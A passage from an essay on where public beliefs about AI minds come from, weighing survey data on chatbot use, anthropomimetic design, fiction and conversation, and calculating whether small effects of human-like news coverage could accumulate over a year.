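Besides the news, the most obvious source of beliefs about AI is using chatbots, and more than a billion people now use AI. According to *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 65 percent of American adults said in May 2026 that they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. The figure depends on the question, and in February, 51 percent told Pew Research Center that they did not use chatbots at all. About one adult in ten uses them for emotional support, according to another Pew Research Center (2026) report. Their own conversations give these people far more vivid evidence about whether a chatbot seems to care than a newspaper can.

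Frequent users think better of AI in nearly every survey, but they could be using it because they already liked it. National trends suggest that use doesn't always improve opinion, since the public has stayed wary as use has grown, and young adults' views have worsened most. Gallup (2026) reports that 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2024. Either something else, possibly including the news, is lowering opinion, or using AI can itself put people off. Rainie and Anderson found some support for the second explanation. Among people who used language models, 39 percent thought they were becoming too dependent on the models and 22 percent had felt manipulated.

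Companies influence beliefs through the design of their chatbots. Freire and colleagues use the term "anthropomimesis" for deliberately building in human-like cues such as names, voices and the word "I". Users encounter these cues without a journalist in between, but a newspaper that prints a chatbot's replies exposes people who have never used the chatbot to the same design. The sources of belief therefore overlap, and there may be no single correct figure for how much each contributes. If a person reads about Sydney and then asks a chatbot whether it is lonely, both the article and the conversation contribute to what that person believes.

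Fiction seems less prominent in people's ideas about AI than critics might expect. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 29 percent named chatbots, while 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction. But the first technology people think of may not reflect what influenced them most. Someone could think of ChatGPT and still expect it to behave like the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

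In late 2024, 34 percent of the main AIMS sample had talked with friends or family about robots or AI, slightly more than the 29 percent who had talked with a machine. Almost half had done none of the things on the survey's list. The influence of conversations with friends is also hard to separate from that of the news, because a friend may be repeating a headline or a social media post.

People can believe a machine is human-like without any outside source telling them so, as the ELIZA effect shows. Freire and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which viewers of a classic animation by Heider and Simmel saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of triangles and circles.

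One comparison suggests that the news adds little to the public's beliefs about AI's feelings. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers and the public did not differ significantly in their forecasts of when AI will have subjective experience. The median probability that it already does was 1 percent among researchers and 5 percent among the public. The researchers work on these systems and depend less on newspapers to learn about them, so the forecasts should have differed a lot if news coverage had badly misled the public. This is weak evidence, since the researchers read newspapers too and some of the public's views may come from researchers whom journalists quoted.

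### Can a tiny effect add up?

Hou and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.02 standard deviations from one set of articles. Whether an effect that small matters depends on how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every human-like article moves a reader's belief by 0.02 standard deviations and that the reader sees one a week. If a share r of the effect is left after a week, the total after a year is

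0.02 × (1 + r + r² + … + r⁵¹)

| How fast each effect fades | Total after 52 weekly articles (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| It never fades | 1.04 |
| It halves every three months | 0.36 |
| It halves every two weeks | 0.07 |
| It halves every three days | 0.025 |

A year of reading produces a very large change in a reader's beliefs if the effect of each article never fades, but hardly more change than a single article if the effect halves every three days.

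Experiments on political news suggest that the effects of how a story is framed fade, though the speed varies. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson found that the effects of differently framed articles about campaign finance had gone ten days later. In *Getting Real* (2011), Lecheler and de Vreese could still detect the effect of a news frame after two weeks. Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) found that when people see opposing messages some time apart, the later one tends to have more influence because the effect of the earlier one has faded. People who form a definite opinion when they first read about an issue hold on to it for longer. None of these experiments was about AI.

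The example also favors the critics by assuming that people read an article describing AI in human-like terms every week. Nguyen and Wischnewski found words for thinking or knowing in only about one in eleven articles about language models. Someone who read one random article about language models a week would see fewer than five a year with such words. Even if the effect never faded, it would total about 0.09 standard deviations, and articles read in between that describe AI in machine-like terms could cancel part of that.

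The calculation also treats all articles as equally memorable. Freire and colleagues cite the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's argument that human-like ideas about non-human things spread because they are easy to remember and pass on. If so, people would remember and share a story like Sydney's more than a routine explainer. Researchers could ask people which stories about AI they remember, then check whether those who remember Sydney see more of a mind in chatbots than people with similar habits who don't.
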